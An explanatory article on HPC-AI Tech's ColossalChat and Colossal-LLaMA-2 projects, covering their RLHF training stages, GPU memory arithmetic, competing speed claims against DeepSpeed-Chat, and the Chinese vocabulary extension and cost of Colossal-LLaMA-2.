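# ColossalChat and Colossal-LLaMA-2: Yang You's low-cost open replications of ChatGPT-style models

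## Background: Yang You, Colossal-AI and the cost of training a chatbot

ColossalChat and Colossal-LLaMA-2 are open language-model projects from HPC-AI Tech, a Singapore company that develops Colossal-AI, free software for training large neural networks. ColossalChat, released in March 2023, reproduces in public code the training stages that OpenAI had described for ChatGPT's predecessors. For Colossal-LLaMA-2, released in September 2023, the company further trained Meta's published language model LLaMA-2, mainly to improve its Chinese. HPC-AI Tech advertised both projects as low-cost. Yang You, the company's founder and chairman, is a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore and the researcher most closely associated with both projects.

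### Yang You and Colossal-AI

Yang You came to language models from supercomputing. Yang You's curriculum vitae lists a master's degree from Tsinghua University and a doctorate from Berkeley (2015 to 2020). On the page *Welcome to Yang You's homepage!*, Yang You names James Demmel as doctoral adviser. The best-known papers from those years are about training models faster. A 2018 paper showed how to cut training on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to minutes, and a 2020 paper showed how to train Google's language model BERT in 76 minutes. Both methods depend on large batches. Adding processors to a training run increases the number of examples per update, and beyond some point the model learns worse unless the update rule also changes.

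Yang You's post in Singapore began in August 2020, and HPC-AI Tech began a year later. According to his CV, the company has raised $70 million. It also rents out time on GPUs, the graphics chips used for nearly all such training, and the Colossal-AI project page opens with an offer of credits for this service. Most of the published numbers about ColossalChat and Colossal-LLaMA-2 therefore come from a company that sells computing time.

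Most researchers write code for one GPU, but a large model does not fit on one. Colossal-AI addresses this with a single interface to several ways of dividing the work among GPUs, described in *Colossal-AI* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a paper with Yang You as last author. Data parallelism gives every GPU a full copy of the model and a different slice of the data. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices, pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a run of consecutive layers, and sequence parallelism divides long inputs.

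The paper's headline speedup of 2.76 times comes from splitting matrices along two dimensions instead of the usual one, in a test of a vision model on 64 older GPUs. On eight GPUs of the same machine, one of the newer splits was about 12% slower than the one-dimensional split. The gains are real but depend a good deal on the hardware, and the headline speedup was not measured on a chatbot.

### What outsiders could and could not use in early 2023

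OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without publishing the model, its code or its data, so outsiders could send it questions but could not retrain it or inspect its internals.

Meta's LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), was the main alternative. Synced's *ColossalChat* (2023), the launch announcement as published on a technology news site, notes that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the much larger GPT-3 on most benchmarks, but that its licence ruled out commercial use and its answers were poor because nobody had trained it to follow instructions. A Stanford group had supplied some of that training with Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on examples the group generated with OpenAI's models. Alpaca's training had no stage in which the model learned from judgements of its answers, and its data were only in English.

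Other groups saw the same gap as HPC-AI Tech. Hartford's *Rise of the Open Source ChatGPT Clones* lists Open-Assistant and OpenChatKit as earlier attempts to let anyone build a ChatGPT-like system. Microsoft's DeepSpeed team, which makes a rival training library, wrote in *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Yazdani Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) that the community still lacked an accessible pipeline covering every stage. The paper appeared in August, months after ColossalChat.

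All of these projects started from a model that someone else had pretrained, which matters for any claim about their cost. HPC-AI Tech's *65-billion-parameter large model pretraining accelerated by 38%* puts the typical cost of a single pretraining run at millions of dollars. Meta had already paid for pretraining, so the open projects had to pay only for the training that followed.

### The stages of training

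During pretraining, the network learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The resulting base model is good at continuing a document but unreliable at doing what a user asks.

To close that gap, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using a three-step method described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 40 hired contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model trained on them much as it had on ordinary text.

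The second step builds a reward model. For some 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked several of the model's outputs, and a separate network learned to give each answer a score that agreed with the rankings. If $y_w$ is the answer people preferred for prompt $x$ and $y_l$ the one they liked less, the training minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer pulls ahead. Only the difference between scores counts, so a score means nothing on its own.

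In the third step the model writes its own answers (to 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization, PPO, adjusts the model towards higher scores. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF, though people often use that name for all three steps together. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

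Here $\rho$ is the probability of an answer under the updated model divided by its probability before the update, and $A$ measures how much better the answer scored than expected. Clipping $\rho$ discourages large changes to the model in a single update.

The results explain why replicators wanted the later stages as well as SFT. Ouyang and colleagues' raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. However, that comparison measures the combined benefit of SFT and RLHF, so it doesn't show how much Alpaca missed by using SFT alone.

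Colossal-LLaMA-2 relies mainly on continual pretraining, which resumes next-token training of an existing base model on new text, such as text in a language that was scarce in the original training data. This requires no example answers or rankings.

"Open weights" means a developer has published the trained parameters for download. The developer may not have released the code or data, and the licence may forbid commercial use, as LLaMA's did.

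### Why RLHF needs so much memory

PPO uses at least four models at once, according to *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023). The actor is the chatbot being trained. The critic predicts the score an answer will receive, which supplies the "expectations" in $A$. Training updates both. The reward model and a copy of the SFT model stay frozen. The copy is there to keep the actor from drifting into odd text that happens to score well.

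Training a model takes far more memory than storing it. In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) counted the memory needed in the usual set-up, which combines the Adam update rule with mixed precision (16-bit numbers for most of the calculation, 32-bit numbers for the updates). Each parameter takes 16 bytes, made up of 2 for its 16-bit value, 2 for its gradient (which indicates the direction in which to adjust it), 4 for a 32-bit master copy and 8 for two running averages that Adam maintains. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still follows this convention. A frozen model, whose parameters are not updated, needs only the 2-byte values.

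If all four models are the same size, the sum looks like this:

| Model | Status | Bytes per parameter | At 120 million parameters | At 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | trained | 16 | 1.92 GB | 128 GB |
| Critic | trained | 16 | 1.92 GB | 128 GB |
| SFT model | frozen | 2 | 0.24 GB | 16 GB |
| Reward model | frozen | 2 | 0.24 GB | 16 GB |
| Total | | 36 | 4.32 GB | 288 GB |

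The small case fits on a gaming card, but the large one would fill more than three 80 GB A100s, Nvidia's leading data-centre GPU at the time.

These totals leave out activations, the intermediate results a network keeps while it computes gradients. Activations grow with the length of the text and the number of examples processed together, so they can't be expressed as a fixed amount per parameter. Rajbhandari and colleagues give about 60 GB for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, or 8 GB if the software discards most of the activations and recomputes them later, which increases computation by a third.

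The four models don't have to be the same size. HPC-AI Tech's *Replicate ChatGPT Training Quickly and Affordable with Open Source Colossal-AI* assumes that the original used an actor and SFT model of 175 billion parameters each, and a critic and reward model of 6 billion each. At 18 bytes per parameter for each pair of trained and frozen models, that comes to about 3,260 GB. The company estimated at least 64 A100s, or 5,120 GB, which is believable because activations and working space also take up memory. Yao and colleagues paired a 13-billion-parameter actor with a 350-million-parameter reward model, which takes just over half the memory of four equal models.

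Later methods, which were not available to a team writing code in February 2023, avoid part of the problem. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists several, including direct preference optimization, that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model. They also need no critic, which leaves one trained model and one frozen reference model, or 18 bytes per parameter.

### Four ways to make it fit

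**ZeRO** reduces duplication in data parallelism, where every GPU ordinarily stores the same 16 bytes per parameter. It divides these bytes among the GPUs in three stages. The first splits the master copies and running averages, the second also splits the gradients, and the third also splits the 16-bit parameter values. *Zero redundancy distributed learning with differential privacy* (2023) gives the memory needed per GPU at the last two stages as $2 + 14/N$ and $16/N$ bytes per parameter on $N$ GPUs. For one model of 8 billion parameters being trained on eight GPUs, memory use per GPU falls from 128 GB to 44 GB at the first stage, 30 GB at the second and 16 GB at the third. Rajbhandari and colleagues found that the first two stages add no communication between GPUs and the third increases it by about half.

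By this arithmetic, four models of 7 billion parameters should take about 105 GB per GPU with first-stage ZeRO on eight GPUs. That is reasonably close to the 111.8 GB that Santacroce and colleagues estimated for LLaMA-7B, though they added another 101.3 GB for activations. They scaled both figures up from a smaller model because the full procedure would not run on their eight A100s.

ZeRO doesn't help someone with a single GPU, because it works by splitting data across several. **Gemini**, the memory manager in Colossal-AI, does help. It keeps part of the model in the computer's ordinary memory, which is larger and cheaper than a GPU's, and moves each piece to the GPU when it is needed. The idea comes from PatrickStar, a system that Fang, Zhu and colleagues built at Tencent and described in a 2021 paper co-authored by Yang You. An earlier method, ZeRO-Offload, fixed in advance which data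 to keep in each kind of memory, so it could crash when the GPU was full even if ordinary memory was half empty.

In *Meet Gemini*, Fang describes the alternative, in which the software records how much GPU memory each operation needs during the first few steps. Before each later operation, it frees that much space by moving out the data that the calculation will need last. PatrickStar also groups parameters into equal-sized blocks, because many small transfers use the connection inefficiently. It writes gradients over 16-bit values that are no longer in use, which reduces memory use from 16 bytes per parameter to 14.

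Moving data back and forth takes time, and Rajbhandari and colleagues cite earlier systems that spent up to half of their training time on it. Better engineering has greatly reduced this. In *Elixir*, a paper from HPC-AI Tech and Yang You, Huang, Fang and colleagues (2022) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on one 40 GB A100 at 84% of normal GPU efficiency. By the 16-byte rule, that card has room for only 2.5 billion parameters. Data can also be moved to disk. In the example that accompanies Colossal-AI's *NVMe offload*, this reduces a very small model's memory use by about 1 GB and takes 10% longer.

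Offloading also explains how RLHF on an 8-billion-parameter model could fit on one 80 GB card, as the company claims. Four sets of 16-bit values take up 64 GB. The remaining 192 GB of master copies and running averages can be kept in ordinary memory if the machine has enough, though a typical desktop does not.

**LoRA** (low-rank adaptation) reduces the number of parameters that need training. It freezes each large matrix $W$ and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 128, the trainable parameters fall from 16.8 million to about 1 million. Gradients and running averages shrink in proportion, so each model needs little more than 2 bytes of memory per parameter. Santacroce and colleagues measured 68 GB per GPU for PPO with LoRA on LLaMA-7B, including activations, against their estimate of 220 GB without LoRA. They never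 ran the full version because it was too expensive, so they could not compare the quality of the resulting chatbots.

**Quantization** stores each parameter of a trained model in fewer bits, usually with some loss of accuracy. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 GB to 3.5 GB, small enough for a home computer's graphics card. This lowers the cost of running a chatbot but not the cost of producing one.

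### The releases in order

- **14 February 2023.** The first open code for ChatGPT-style training with Colossal-AI appears, by the date in DataFunTalk's *Low‑Cost Open‑Source Replication of ChatGPT Using Colossal‑AI*. Synced's *Open Source Solution Replicates ChatGPT Training Process* (2023) covers it on 22 February, and the company's press release, HPC-AI Tech's *Colossal-AI Releases Open Source Framework for ChatGPT Replication* (2023), follows on 13 March.
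- **29 March 2023.** Synced carries the announcement of ColossalChat, which applies the full procedure to LLaMA and adds a dataset in English and Chinese.
- **September 2023.** HPC-AI Tech releases the 7-billion-parameter Colossal-LLaMA-2. The project page for Colossal-AI gives 8.5 billion tokens of further training and a cost of "a few hundred dollars".
- **January 2024.** The 13-billion-parameter version follows, with 25 billion tokens and a stated cost of $5,000.

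## ColossalChat: how it was trained, what was released and how well it worked

ColossalChat applies the three InstructGPT steps to LLaMA and includes training code for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter sizes. HPC-AI Tech called the code package Coati, for ColossalAI Talking Intelligence, and used the same name for the resulting models (Coati-7B is the 7-billion-parameter chatbot).

### The question-answer pairs

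Paying people to write example answers for SFT is expensive. According to the announcement on Synced, HPC-AI Tech put together about 104,000 pairs in English and Chinese for roughly $900, a little under a cent each. That figure covers only annotation, not computing time or salaries. The team started with real questions from social media and expanded the set by self-instruct, in which a strong language model is shown a few example instructions and generates more like them. For this they used an OpenAI model through the company's paid programming interface (API). SFT on such data trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger one.

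Fuzhao Xue, Zangwei Zheng and Yang You created the dataset, InstructionWild. According to Ecosyste.ms' *InstructionWild*, an index entry for the repository, the repository went up on 28 March 2023, the day before the announcement. One catalogue in that entry lists the dataset's size as 52,000, so there are probably 52,000 pairs in each language. HPC-AI Tech described the questions as more realistic and diverse than those in other self-instruct datasets, but included no measurement of this in the announcement.

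### Supervised fine-tuning and the reward model

The SFT step is ordinary, and the README in Colossal-AI's repository has commands for running it on modest hardware. With LoRA, training a 7-billion-parameter model uses at most about 19 GB on a single 24 GB card. Gemini can train all the parameters on the same card if the computer has enough ordinary memory (close to 90 GB, by the 16-byte rule). The commands don't cover PPO, which needs four models instead of one. They also appear to cap the dataset at 512 examples, so they look more like a trial run than the recipe for Coati-7B.

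The source of the reward model's training data is less clear. The announcement and the README both describe people manually ranking different answers to the same prompt, but neither identifies the people or the answers. The code contains loaders for two public collections of ranked answers, rm-static and hh-rlhf, the latter from the AI company Anthropic. Each record holds a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. In an early copy of the README, the sample command saves the trained reward model as "rmstatic.pt". HPC-AI Tech most likely used rm-static and collected no rankings of its own.

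If so, the training differed from InstructGPT's in two ways. OpenAI's contractors ranked answers from the models OpenAI was training, whereas these rankings are of answers from other models. Both collections are also in English, so they include no rankings of Chinese answers, although the chatbot was advertised as bilingual.

The sample command selects a loss called "log_exp". The name matches one of two equivalent formulas for the InstructGPT ranking loss in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. That loss is 0.69 when the two answers being compared score the same, 0.13 when the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower.

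### The PPO stage

PPO alternates between two phases. In the first, which the announcement calls "make experience", the actor answers a batch of prompts, the other three models evaluate the answers, and the software stores the results in a buffer. In the second, the software uses the buffer to update the actor and the critic.

WalkingLabs' *PPO-RLHF*, an online tutorial, gives the usual form of the penalty for drifting from the SFT model, in which every token $y_t$ earns

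$$r_t = -\beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\big),$$

and the last token also earns the reward model's score for the whole answer. Here $s_t$ is the text so far, $\pi_\theta$ is the actor's probability for the token, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the SFT model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the actor gives a token a probability of 0.5 where the SFT model gave it 0.1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, choosing that token costs 0.16 points.

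The actor learns from PPO's clipped objective, and the loss in PyTorch's documentation is the negative of this objective. With a clipping limit $\epsilon$ of 0.2, a token that turned out better than expected (a positive advantage $A_t$) brings no further gain once the update has made it 20% more likely. For a token that turned out worse than expected, the gain stops once it is 20% less likely. The update can still correct mistakes, because the objective uses the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms. If a bad token has become 50% more likely, the unclipped term is the smaller one, so the full penalty applies.

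The critic has its own loss, because the advantages $A_t$ are only as good as its predictions. *全面解读PPO算法*, a Chinese tutorial on PPO, reproduces the version in Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat:

$$L_{\text{value}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\max\big((V-R)^2,\ (V_{\text{clip}}-R)^2\big).$$

$V$ is the critic's prediction, $R$ is the return it is trained to predict, and $V_{\text{clip}}$ is the prediction limited to a fixed distance from its earlier value. Because the loss uses the larger of the two squared errors, moving the prediction beyond that distance in one update doesn't lower the loss any further. A simpler critic would use only $(V - R)^2$.

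ColossalChat adds one more term, the PTX loss, which is plain text prediction on answers $y^*$ from a dataset:

$$L_{\text{PTX}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t}).$$

The software sums the policy, value and PTX losses before each update. According to the announcement, PTX is meant to stop the model from forgetting what it knew before PPO. Yao and colleagues describe the same feature in InstructGPT as mixing in the pretraining objective to protect scores on public benchmarks, and note that other replications often left it out. ColossalChat deserves some credit for including it. But the README gives the same sample record for the "pretrain dataset" as for SFT, a question about popular mobile games in Asia with its answer. On data like that, PTX amounts to more SFT. It would help the actor remember how to answer questions, but it's less clear that it would protect what LLaMA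 learned from ordinary text.

Following the recipe took some guesswork. In the early README, the sample commands for all three stages start from plain LLaMA-7B, although PPO should start from the SFT model. Xiaoduo AI's *如何使用ColossalAI-Chat复现RLHF流程并训练自己的大语言模型?* describes a user's run through the stages with a small BLOOM model. The user could not tell from the documentation whether the reward model should start from the original model or the SFT model. To finish quickly, the user reused the SFT data for PPO, so the run shows that the code executes but not that it improves a chatbot.

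### What HPC-AI Tech released

The training code and dataset were public from the start. An online demo of Coati-7B needed no registration but ran only from 29 March to 5 April 2023 because of "resource constraints", according to the early README. For people who wanted to run a model themselves, the company supplied code for 8-bit and 4-bit quantization. At 4 bits, a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 4 GB of GPU memory for short outputs of 128 tokens, which is plausible because the parameters alone take 3.5 GB.

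The project does not appear to have released ColossalChat's trained weights. The announcement has an entry for "model weights", but the text beside it is about reproducing the model quickly on a single server. Neither version of the README links to weights for Coati, and under the early one, users had to supply their own copy of LLaMA. The Colossal-AI project page has download links for the weights of Colossal-LLaMA-2 and a video model, but for ColossalChat it links only to code, a blog post, a demo and a tutorial. Someone may have posted the weights elsewhere, but on this evidence, anyone who wanted Coati-7B after the demo closed had to train it.

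HPC-AI Tech also claimed to be the first with a complete RLHF pipeline based on LLaMA, from data collection to PPO. It was not the first to publish RLHF code, because the research group CarperAI had released trlX, a library for training language models with PPO, in late 2022. Microsoft later used trlX's function for calculating advantages in DeepSpeed-Chat, according to a comment in the code. HPC-AI Tech may have been the first to package RLHF code with a LLaMA recipe and a bilingual dataset, but ChatLLaMA, which Yao and colleagues list among the open efforts, had a similar aim at about the same time.

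The README places Coati under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use, but the announcement prohibits any commercial use of ColossalChat. The licensing is confusing partly because "Coati" means both the code and the model. HPC-AI Tech wrote the code and could license it as it liked, but a model trained with that code on LLaMA and InstructionWild is subject to other parties' terms. Meta licensed LLaMA for non-commercial use only, and OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to develop competing models. A company could avoid both restrictions by running the same code on a different base model with its own data, but it would have to pay for the data.

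### Was it comparable to ChatGPT?

The announcement states that ColossalChat achieves "comparable results to ChatGPT and GPT-3.5" with fewer than 10 billion parameters. It supports this with a handful of sample outputs, including a quiz answer, an email and an algorithm, but provides no benchmark results or side-by-side tests against either model.

The README compares ColossalChat with Alpaca-7B, using GPT-4 as the judge. HPC-AI Tech ran the test with the answers in both orders because such judges can favour whichever answer comes first.

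| Order of answers | Coati-7B better | Alpaca-7B better | Coati-7B average score | Alpaca-7B average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B first | 41 | 38 | 7.13 | 7.06 |
| Coati-7B first | 45 | 33 | 7.31 | 6.82 |
| Both orders | 86 | 71 | 7.22 | 6.94 |

Each model did better when its answer came first. Over both orders, Coati-7B won 55% of the 157 decided cases. Even if those judgements were independent, two equally good models would produce a gap at least that wide about a quarter of the time. The judgements probably weren't independent, since the two orders presumably used the same questions. Coati-7B may well have been slightly better than Alpaca-7B, but this test can't establish that.

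The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the two models had different SFT data. The Coati-7B in the table may not even have gone through PPO, since the sample commands save the output of the SFT step under the name "Coati-7B". HPC-AI Tech said the tested model was an old version and that a new one was "around the corner", but the README has no results for a newer one.

HPC-AI Tech was much franker in the README than in the announcement. During the week of the demo, it warned in the README that Coati was "just a baby model" that might give incorrect information. It reported that Coati could not count the items in a list, was weak at reasoning and calculation, and tended to repeat its last sentence because it failed to produce the token that ends an answer. Coati also handled languages other than English poorly, even though the company had advertised "bilingual proficiency"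 in the announcement. The company attributed this weakness to LLaMA's mostly English pretraining.

Other failings came from the SFT data, which had no summarization tasks and no conversations of more than one turn, so Coati could not follow up on its own answers as ChatGPT could. The data also had no examples of harmful requests being refused, because everything OpenAI's API had generated for it complied with OpenAI's policy. When a question contained a false premise, the model made up facts to fit it. Anthropic's collection includes rankings that favour harmless answers, so a thorough PPO stage might have taught some refusals, but HPC-AI Tech still listed "lack of safety" as a limitation.

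### Speed and memory

In February 2023, before ColossalChat had its name, HPC-AI Tech advertised that the software could train models 7.73 times faster on a single server and handle models 10.3 times larger on a single GPU. It also advertised a demonstration with 120 million parameters that ran in 1.62 GB of GPU memory.

The demonstration is credible but small. Four models of that size take 0.96 GB as 16-bit values, so 1.62 GB is enough if the master copies and running averages are kept in CPU memory. The sample command for the smallest GPT-2 model uses Gemini to do this and processes one example at a time. The script's name indicates that it runs on dummy data, which tests whether the training loop starts.

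The 10.3 is the ratio of 8 billion parameters to the 780 million that standard PyTorch could handle on an 80 GB A100. At 36 bytes per parameter for four models of equal size, 780 million parameters need only 28 GB. The company attributed PyTorch's low limit to the complexity of the process and to fragmented memory. A more carefully tuned baseline would probably have fitted a larger model, making the ratio smaller. The baseline for the 7.73 also seems to be PyTorch, although the company did not say so outright.

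Microsoft reported very different figures. Yao and colleagues timed the PPO stage on eight 40 GB A100s and found DeepSpeed-Chat 6 to 19 times faster than Colossal-AI, but only 1.4 to 10.5 times faster than plain PyTorch with the Hugging Face model library. Taken at face value, those ranges suggest that Colossal-AI was often slower than plain PyTorch, which HPC-AI Tech had reported beating by up to 7.73 times. The two companies almost certainly tested different settings.

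The time spent generating answers probably explains this. In Microsoft's test, prompts and answers were 256 tokens each. Generation accounted for about 20% of the computation but, for a 1.3-billion-parameter actor, most of the time. An actor produces tokens one after another, and the GPU reads the whole model from memory for each one. With 13 billion parameters at 16 bits, that is 26 GB per token, or about 6.7 terabytes for one batch of answers. A 40 GB A100 reads roughly 1.5 terabytes a second, so the reading alone would take over four seconds, with the GPU's arithmetic units mostly idle. Training can process all 512 tokens of prompt and answer at once, which keeps those units busy.

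ZeRO can make generation even slower. If it has split the 16-bit parameters among several GPUs, the GPUs must exchange them again for every token. DeepSpeed-Chat switches to tensor parallelism while generating, so each GPU keeps its own part of every matrix, and it uses GPU routines written for generation. Yao and colleagues report that generation ran up to 15 times faster than in Colossal-AI. This speed matters for total training time because PPO, the stage that includes generation, took 10.8 of the 13.6 hours that all three stages needed for a 13-billion-parameter model.

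Microsoft also reported that Colossal-AI could train a model of at most 1.3 billion parameters on one 40 GB A100, far below the 8 billion that HPC-AI Tech reported on an 80 GB card. Both numbers could be right if Microsoft ran Colossal-AI without moving anything to ordinary memory. At 18 bytes per parameter, a 1.3-billion-parameter actor and Microsoft's usual 350-million-parameter reward model need about 30 GB. With the next actor size in the same model family, 2.7 billion, they need 55 GB, which is more than the 40 GB card holds. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the 80 GB card is possible only by moving some data to ordinary memory.

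HPC-AI Tech answered with a benchmark of its own. The project page still advertises PPO training "up to 10 times faster" without naming the baseline. A note in the README suggests the comparison is with DeepSpeed-Chat. HPC-AI Tech ran ColossalChat on eight 40 GB A100s and published the command so that others could repeat the run. But it took the DeepSpeed-Chat figures from Microsoft's blog post of 12 April 2023 instead of running that system itself, so differences in batch size or text length could account for part of the reported speedup.

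| Result | Measured by | Compared with | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 7.73 times faster | HPC-AI Tech | PyTorch (implied) | One multi-GPU server |
| 8 billion parameters against 780 million | HPC-AI Tech | PyTorch | One 80 GB A100 |
| PPO 6 to 19 times faster | Microsoft | Colossal-AI | Eight 40 GB A100s |
| 6.5 billion parameters against 1.3 billion | Microsoft | Colossal-AI | One 40 GB A100 |
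| PPO up to 10 times faster | HPC-AI Tech | DeepSpeed-Chat's published figures (implied) | Eight 40 GB A100s |

Each company measured its own product and found it faster, so the speed ratios are not a sound basis for choosing between the two systems. Microsoft's explanation of why generation is slow is valid whichever system was faster.

### The code since 2023

HPC-AI Tech's developers next worked on generation. Colossal-AI's *add distributed PPO trainer*, a change dated 7 June 2023, lets some GPUs ("makers") only produce answers while others ("trainers") only train. Colossal-AI's design notes list better scalability as one reason for separating the two roles. The change was not entirely finished, since one of the last entries in its log is "skip ray test" (Ray is the library that coordinates the two groups).

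Developers have kept updating the project since the chatbot's release, changing a training file on Colossal-AI's main branch as recently as August 2025. They also renamed the project's folder in the repository from Chat to ColossalChat, so the 2023 installation commands no longer match. A separate branch, named after GRPO, includes an example script for reinforcement learning. GRPO is a newer reinforcement learning method that needs no critic because it compares several answers to the same prompt with one another.

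## Colossal-LLaMA-2: retraining LLaMA-2 for Chinese on a small budget

ColossalChat's Chinese was poor because LLaMA had been pretrained mostly on English text. Six months after releasing ColossalChat, HPC-AI Tech tried to fix this by continuing the pretraining of LLaMA-2, which Meta had released in July 2023, on 8.5 billion tokens of new text. *One half-day of training using a few hundred dollars yields similar results* (2023), the company's announcement, reports a training time of 15 hours. The result is a base model, so anyone who wants a chatbot still has to fine-tune it.

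### A larger vocabulary

LLaMA-2 splits text into tokens from a fixed list of 32,000. Only about 700 of these are Chinese characters, according to *Dynamic Data Sampler for Cross-Language Transfer Learning in Large Language Models* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which describes a similar model called ChatFlow. Most other Chinese characters take two to four tokens each, according to *Ziya2* (Gan, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a Chinese model built from the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Chinese text therefore takes more computation to process and fills the model's context sooner.

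HPC-AI Tech expanded the vocabulary to 69,104 tokens. Each of the 37,104 new tokens needs two rows of 4,096 numbers, one for reading the token and one for predicting it, which adds about 304 million parameters, between 4% and 5% of the model. HPC-AI Tech describes the size as a compromise, because a small corpus contains too few examples of rare tokens for the model to learn them. It chose the number after "numerous experiments" but does not report their results. Other teams added far fewer tokens. ChatFlow has 8,763 new ones, and Gan and colleagues added 7,400, which made Chinese encoding about 34% more efficient.

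The new rows start as averages of LLaMA-2's existing rows, which should leave its English almost intact at first. English text can still use the old tokens, whose rows have not changed, but 37,104 new tokens now compete with the right token in every prediction. If their rows were random, some could score highly by chance. A row that averages the old rows instead gets the average of their scores, which is far below the most likely token's score when the model is confident.

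It isn't clear from the announcement whether HPC-AI Tech averaged the whole vocabulary or, for each new token, only the old tokens that used to spell it. Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Initialization Loss*, compared the two approaches when adding Hindi to a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model. Averaging only those old tokens worked better, and a refined version matched the whole-vocabulary method's validation loss in less than a sixth of the training steps. A difference of that size would matter when training on only 8.5 billion tokens.

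Independent tests give only mixed support for adding tokens to the vocabulary. In *LLaMA Beyond English*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained two copies of LLaMA on the same 0.5 billion tokens of Chinese, one with a larger vocabulary, and then fine-tuned both on 950,000 example instructions. GPT-4 marked the answers from 0 to 3. The copy with the original vocabulary averaged 2.399. The extended one averaged 2.279, below the 2.379 for a LLaMA with no extra pretraining. The harm may fade with more data, since Chinese LLaMA, which has an extended vocabulary and 30 billion tokens of further training, scored 2.406 in the same test.

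*Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026) reports a similar result for Nepali, where neither way of adding tokens beat continued training without them at the budget tested. One likely reason, given in *Parameter-Efficient Vocabulary Expansion via Cross-Lingual Embedding Alignment* (Soegeng, Qorib and colleagues, 2026), is that new tokens get less training than old ones. *PLLuM* (2025), by contrast, reports a clear gain in efficiency for Polish with very little effect on English. The developers of Chinese-Mixtral concluded in *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024) that extra Chinese tokens make encoding more efficient but don't necessarily improve results on tasks. The larger vocabulary probably made Colossal-LLaMA-2 cheaper to run in Chinese, but it is less likely to explain the model's test scores.

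### Adding Chinese without losing English

Further training changes the same parameters a model uses for English, so training on new text can weaken old abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Zhao and colleagues measured it with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. After training on 0.5 billion tokens of Chinese alone, LLaMA's perplexity fell from 10.2 to 5.2 on Chinese but rose from 14.7 to 198.8 on English. Another group's model, trained on 100 billion tokens that included English and code, reached 3.9 on Chinese and stayed close to LLaMA's original level on English, at 15.0.

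HPC-AI Tech describes three stages of training, although Meta had already done the first, pretraining. In the second, the model trains on high-quality Chinese text, which also teaches it the new tokens. The third replays earlier knowledge, which should limit forgetting because updates that damage old abilities raise the loss, and training corrects them.

The company does not give the proportions, and those used by other teams differ widely. *SambaLingo* (2024) describes LLaMA-2 models trained on one part English to three parts of the new language. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective and Efficient Continual Pre-training of Large Language Models*, used four parts English to one part Chinese for most of their Llama-3 training.

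To keep the mix even, HPC-AI Tech divided each type of data into ten bins and built ten buckets, each with one bin of every type. If a fifth of the data were English, every bucket would be a fifth English, and the model would never train on a long run of Chinese alone. The announcement does not explain how this fits with the separate training stages. Perhaps the buckets apply within each stage.

Better data should help too, because the model then needs less new text and has less opportunity to drift. The company removed duplicates, filtered the text with rules, and scored and classified the most important data. It then sorted texts on the same topic by length and joined them into sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, the longest that LLaMA-2 accepts. This last step only saves money, since a 1,000-token text on its own would leave about three quarters of a full-length sequence empty.

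HPC-AI Tech did not publish tests of the individual steps. The nearest evidence comes from ChatFlow, which Li, Feng and colleagues began training on mostly English text and English–Chinese translations before gradually moving to mostly Chinese. They found that the model scored better in both languages throughout training than one trained on the same data without the schedule. The order of the data seems to matter, but ChatFlow's data mix changed over time, whereas HPC-AI Tech's buckets keep the mix constant.

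### Checking the bill

Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. For 7 billion parameters and 8.5 billion tokens, that is $3.6 \times 10^{20}$ operations. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second, so at 40% of that rate the run needs about 800 GPU-hours. Finishing in 15 hours would take 53 GPUs.

The 40% is a reasonable assumption. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the original models, lists 184,320 A100-hours for pretraining the 7-billion-parameter version, which works out to 41% of peak. HPC-AI Tech's *70 billion parameter LLaMA2 model training accelerated by 195%* (2023) claims about 54% for a model of this size on eight GPUs. At that rate, the run would be cut to about 590 hours.

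For the 13-billion-parameter version, HPC-AI Tech's *Construct Refined 13B Private Model With Just $5000 USD* gives a definite price.

| | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of further training | 8.5 billion | 25 billion |
| Operations | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | 2.0 × 10²¹ |
| A100-hours at 40% of peak | about 800 | about 4,300 |
| Cost according to HPC-AI Tech | "a few hundred dollars" | $5,000 |
| Implied price per GPU-hour | $0.63 if the total was $500 | $1.15 |
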